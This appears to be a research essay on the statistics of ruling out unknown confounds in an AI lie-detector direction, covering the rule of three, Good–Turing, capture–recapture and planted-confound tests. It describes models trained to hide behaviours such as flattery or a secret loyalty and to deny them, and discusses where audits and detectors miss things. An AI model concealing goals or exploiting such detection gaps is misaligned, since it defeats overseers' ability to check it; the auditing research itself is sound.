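A claim to have ruled out 80% of the alternatives would have no clear meaning, because rival explanations have no natural total. Legal wording is one confound, or three if disclaimers, contracts and copyright notices each raise the score separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an analogy from mathematics. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Likewise,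 scoring another thousand texts eliminates every explanation that predicts one of the scores wrongly, but an unlimited number of explanations still fit them all.

Inputs can be counted once someone specifies which ones matter, such as every reply a certain chatbot will give next month. The share of those replies that an unknown confound affects is a definite number, and a random sample can put a limit on it. A search can also find many confounds without reducing that share much. For example, it might find 30 new confounds that each affect one reply in a billion and miss one that affects one reply in 50.

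### No unexplained case in 10,000 texts

Call a text an unexplained case if the detector flags it, careful readers agree that nobody is lying, and no confirmed confound accounts for the flag. If a share *p* of all texts are unexplained cases, a random sample of *n* texts contains none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

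Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of AI models. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%. If 10,000 texts contain no unexplained case, the rate of such cases could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 10 million replies would set off about 3,000 unexplained false alarms.

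People only have to read the texts the detector flags, because only those can be false alarms. If it flags 1% of the 10,000 texts, they read about 100. If they read 10,000 flagged texts from a random million and again found no unexplained case, the bound would fall to 3 in a million. Ruling out confounds that make the detector miss lies takes much more reading, because the missed lies are somewhere among the 99% of texts it doesn't flag.

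The bound depends on what counts as explaining a flagged text. If the list includes a feature as common as negation, most texts contain a listed confound, and a careless reader could attribute almost any flag to one. A stricter rule would accept an explanation only if editing out the confound brings the score below the threshold. The bound also assumes that readers recognise every unexplained case. If they recognise only half, it doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

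The texts must be independent too. Kaur notes that test prompts often come in families built from one template, so they count as fewer independent texts. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 texts count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,000.

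Finally, the sample must come from the kind of text the direction will be used on. A clean result on one distribution of texts places no limit on confounds in another, because a confound may appear only there. Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Persona prompts and bracket quizzes may differ just as much from the text a deployed lie detector will score.

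### Counting causes that appear once

The rule of three applies only when a sample contains no unexplained cases. If a researcher is still discovering causes, the Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next text has a new one:

*f*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of texts and *f*₁ is the number of causes that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the researcher draws 200 texts at random from a detector's false positives and works out the cause of each. Twelve causes appear once and the others at least twice. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of further false positives will have a cause that isn't on the list.

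According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the estimator while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Of the 200 texts, 12 have a cause that no other text shares, so if we set one text aside at random, the probability that its cause is missing from the other 199 is 12/200. Setting a text aside at random is equivalent to drawing a new one after seeing 199, so 12/200 estimates the probability that a new text has a cause not yet seen.

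The estimate can be quite far off in a sample this small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

For 200 texts and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit on the true share is 42%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,300 texts. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the margin, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of causes.

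The 6% is probably spread over several rare causes, because a single cause behind 1.5% of false positives would appear at least once in 200 draws about 95% of the time. Chao's lower bound, which ecologists use for unseen species, estimates the number of unseen causes as at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of causes seen once and twice. If 12 causes appeared once and six appeared twice, the estimate would be at least 144/12, or 12 unseen causes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to deployed machine learning systems, and also counts situations that appear in the data too rarely for reliable performance. Counting rarely seen cases makes sense for confounds too, because one example is seldom enough to confirm a cause.

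Causes are harder to name consistently than species. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the estimator to measure how much its samplers have not yet drawn, and warns that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number seen once. If three of the 12 causes are the same cause under the names "terms of service", "liability clause" and "legal boilerplate", merging them leaves nine seen once and lowers the estimate to 4.5%. Merging too freely makes the estimate too low, because a label like "formal text" could cover all 12.

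The rule of three and Good–Turing both assume random draws, so neither is valid for optimised texts. Prompts from Evolutionary Prompt Optimization tend to be variations on one another, so two hundred of them might have only three causes, each appearing dozens of times. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of unseen causes would then be zero, only because the optimiser kept returning to the same few. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if a tester wrote each in response to the last. By that standard, an optimisation run that tries 76,800 variants is also one trial. The 200 highest-scoring passages in a corpus aren't a random sample of the flagged passages either.

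### Comparing two searches

Optimised text can still contribute to an estimate that compares lists of confounds. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals they catch, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have tags. If the two catches have *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals, *n*₁₂ of which are in both, the estimated population is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*n*₁₂.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) discusses this method, known as capture–recapture, as a way to estimate how many causes exist. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version from software security, in which reviewers find flaws, leave them unfixed, and count how many a separate team also finds.

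Suppose a corpus search finds 12 confounds and an optimiser finds 10, with 6 in common. The optimiser found half of the corpus search's 12, so its 10 are presumably half of all the confounds, which puts the total at 20. The two searches together found 16, which leaves 4 that neither found. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With 5 in common the total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

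The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every confound is equally easy to find. The second assumption is unlikely to hold. In an invented example, two independent searches each have a 90% chance of finding an easy confound and a 10% chance of finding a hard one.

| | Easy confounds | Hard confounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Expected finds per search | 9 | 3 | 12 |
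| Expected finds in common | 8.1 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

The estimate is 12 × 12/8.4, or about 17, but the true number is 40. The searches' results overlap so much because both mostly find the easy confounds. Adding another 50 confounds that neither search could find would not change the estimate.

Two language models that propose explanations are likely to share blind spots of this kind, because they were trained on similar text. A corpus search and an optimiser may instead each find what the other misses, in which case their results will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

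### Planting confounds on purpose

Planting known confounds and counting how many a search recovers measures coverage more directly. *Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions the same approach for rating security testers. If a search recovers 12 of 20 planted confounds, its recall is 60%. If it also finds 9 natural ones, the estimated total of natural confounds is 9/0.6, or 15, leaving about 6 unfound. This estimate is valid only if natural confounds are as easy to find as planted ones.

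*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this type, contains over 2,000 functions with known behaviour. An agent could run each function on inputs of its choice and then had to describe it. Some functions scored words by their association with a concept, such as road transport. Others returned a country's capital, except for countries in one region. The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models are much stronger, so this figure is mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the failures are still relevant.

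The agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. They could also miss a small region where a function behaved differently. Giving the GPT-4 agent ten example words to start from raised its success rate on concept functions from 56% to 89%. This was a generous hint, because two of the ten words were related to the concept, but the result still suggests that an agent looking for confounds should start with a corpus search rather than its own guesses.

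Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) came closer to searching for confounds in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They built 130 image recognisers that depend on something besides the object, such as a bird detector whose score falls when there is no beach. Their agent proposes an explanation for a recogniser's scores, generates images that should score high or low if the explanation is right, and tries again if they don't.

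Li and colleagues also built ten recognisers with two planted dependencies each. When a high score required both, as for a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either was enough, it found both in only one of five. They suggest that the agent stops once it has found one. Ten recognisers are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but either dependency is usually enough for a lie detector, which might fire on fiction or on legal wording. An agent should therefore keep searching after its first success, using texts from which the confounds it has found have been removed.

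Recall also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and not to admit to it. An agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on average with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. The low success rate of prompt optimisation on ContextBench's planted passwords therefore also depends on both the search and how the passwords were planted.

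### Do planted confounds resemble natural ones?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives evidence that planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find. It examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes, and compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. For the models trained on baking, the difference alone revealed the subject. An agent given these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A confound that a direction picks up from ordinary training examples would leave no such trace.

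In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that an easy test is informative when a method fails it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted further decisions. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based methods improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. They reason that tools that do poorly in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models.

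However, the setting may put some tools at a disadvantage. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training had damaged the Pando models, whose reasoning looked much less natural than the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with the same rules, using a gentler method. One tool, which reads likely next words from activations, tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it means a tool could fail on a planted behaviour because the model is damaged, and do better on a natural one.

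Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the confound in the direction and leaving the model alone. In Klein's notation, the aim is to turn a score of *T* into *T* + *aN*. They can add a small multiple of a nuisance direction to the honesty direction, which sets the strength of the confound exactly, or include the nuisance in most of the dishonest training examples, which is how a natural confound would arise. In a different kind of audit, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) similarly plants effects of known size in real answers from three language models, keeping the structure of the data. It also includes datasets with nothing planted, where any reported effect is a false alarm. False alarms would be harder to identify for an honesty direction, because any direction may also have natural confounds. Sheshadri and colleagues had the same difficulty with quirks already present in their original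 model.

Testing a search on natural confounds that researchers already know about avoids the question of whether the confounds are realistic. *UNMASK* passed such a test by rediscovering word overlap and negation. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for finding unexpected associations in models that link images and text, was tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the type of bird. Without labels for the background or the type of bird, it picked out water, ocean, trees and forest. But known confounds are probably easier to find than average, because somebody has already found them. Haklay and colleagues also warn that a language model's training data may include descriptions of them.

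Tests that use planted confounds have a similar bias. Someone has to think of a confound before planting it, so these tests can't measure how well a search finds confounds that nobody would think of.

### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

If two explanations predict the same score for every tested text, those texts can't distinguish between them. Editing a text might distinguish them, as it can with legal wording and negation, but only after someone has thought of both explanations.

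Some of these alternatives are harmless. If two explanations agree on every reply the detector will ever score, a company that only wants to catch lies can ignore the difference. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued similarly that science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, whether or not they are true in other respects. His critics replied that even this goes beyond the evidence, since a rival theory may fit every observation so far but make different predictions about future ones. The dangerous alternatives for a lie detector are those that agree on the replies used in testing but disagree on replies it scores later.

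Such alternatives are easy to invent. For example, a direction might track dishonesty in every text tested so far and the weather in all others. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, sets this type of rival aside because it casts the same doubt on every claim. He is concerned with serious alternatives that scientists have failed to think of, which he argues has happened repeatedly in the past. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, but in each case nobody had yet thought of the later theory. He concludes that scientists today are probably in the same position, although he accepts that history is fallible evidence.

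A language model that proposes confounds has this problem of unconceived alternatives, because it can rule out only the explanations it proposes. Li and colleagues' agent did worse when the planted dependency contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. They suspect that the underlying model's expectations narrowed its hypotheses. Lie detectors have also fired on unexpected inputs, such as a request to print "do as i say". The Gemma 4 probe that failed after passing three tests may also have had an unlisted confound, though the listed ones could explain the failure too.

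Philip Kitcher, one of several philosophers who have replied to Stanford, argues that nobody should give up a theory because of a mere possibility. He asks doubters to "give us a rival explanation", so that scientists can judge whether it is serious. This is reasonable for a theory with centuries of support, but less so for a direction fitted to a hundred examples.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that an individual scientist may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole would find. By the same reasoning, several searches together could find alternatives that a single search would miss. This argument is weaker when the searches are similar, and ten copies of one language model are closer to a single scientist than to a community.

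Others reply that a new theory often preserves much of the old one. Discovering a confound also usually leaves much of the original finding in place. For example, learning that disclaimers set off a detector narrows the claim that it tracks dishonesty, but the evidence that it catches lies still holds.

The problem is also less severe for searches that return texts. A corpus search or an optimiser can find a harmless text that scores high even if nobody can explain why. The text shows that some alternative is affecting the score, even if nobody has thought of that alternative yet, and it counts as an unexplained case in the rule of three. These searches are still limited by which texts they can reach.

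### What a failed search is worth

A search can't rule out alternatives that nobody has thought of, but finding nothing can make a serious confound less likely. Suppose a researcher starts out 80% sure that a direction has a serious unlisted confound, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that each search would find the confound half the time if it exists and would never report one that doesn't. Each failed search then halves the odds, to 2 to 1 (67%) after one failure and 1 to 2 (33%) after three.

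This assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently of the others. The table compares that case with two others in which a single search is just as likely to find the confound, but the searches share blind spots. In the middle column, if the confound exists, there is a 20% chance that no search can find it. In the last column, every search after the first repeats the first.

| Failed searches | Independent searches | 20% chance that no search can reach it | Same search repeated |
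|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 44% | 67% |

In the middle column, more searching of the same kind never brings the probability below 44%. Only a different kind of search that can reach some of the remaining confounds would lower it further. Combining a corpus search, an optimiser and a language model's proposals is therefore more useful than running any one of them many times.

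A search must also be able to come up empty on a good direction. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it reports a serious confound when there is one, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one when there isn't. Each failure multiplies the odds by

(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

Kaur uses this ratio to compare safety tests. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failed search lowers the researcher's probability from 80% to 31%. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, the probability falls only to 73%, even though the search is just as good at finding real confounds. An optimiser could easily have a *q*₀ that high, because it finds high-scoring text for almost any direction.

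Researchers can estimate *q*₁ by planting confounds. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because it requires a direction known to have no serious confound. The chance that no search could find a given confound is harder still to estimate, since people can only plant confounds they have thought of. The best evidence would come from confounds discovered later in other ways, such as through user complaints about false alarms. For example, users might report ten causes of false alarms, of which the earlier searches had found only six.
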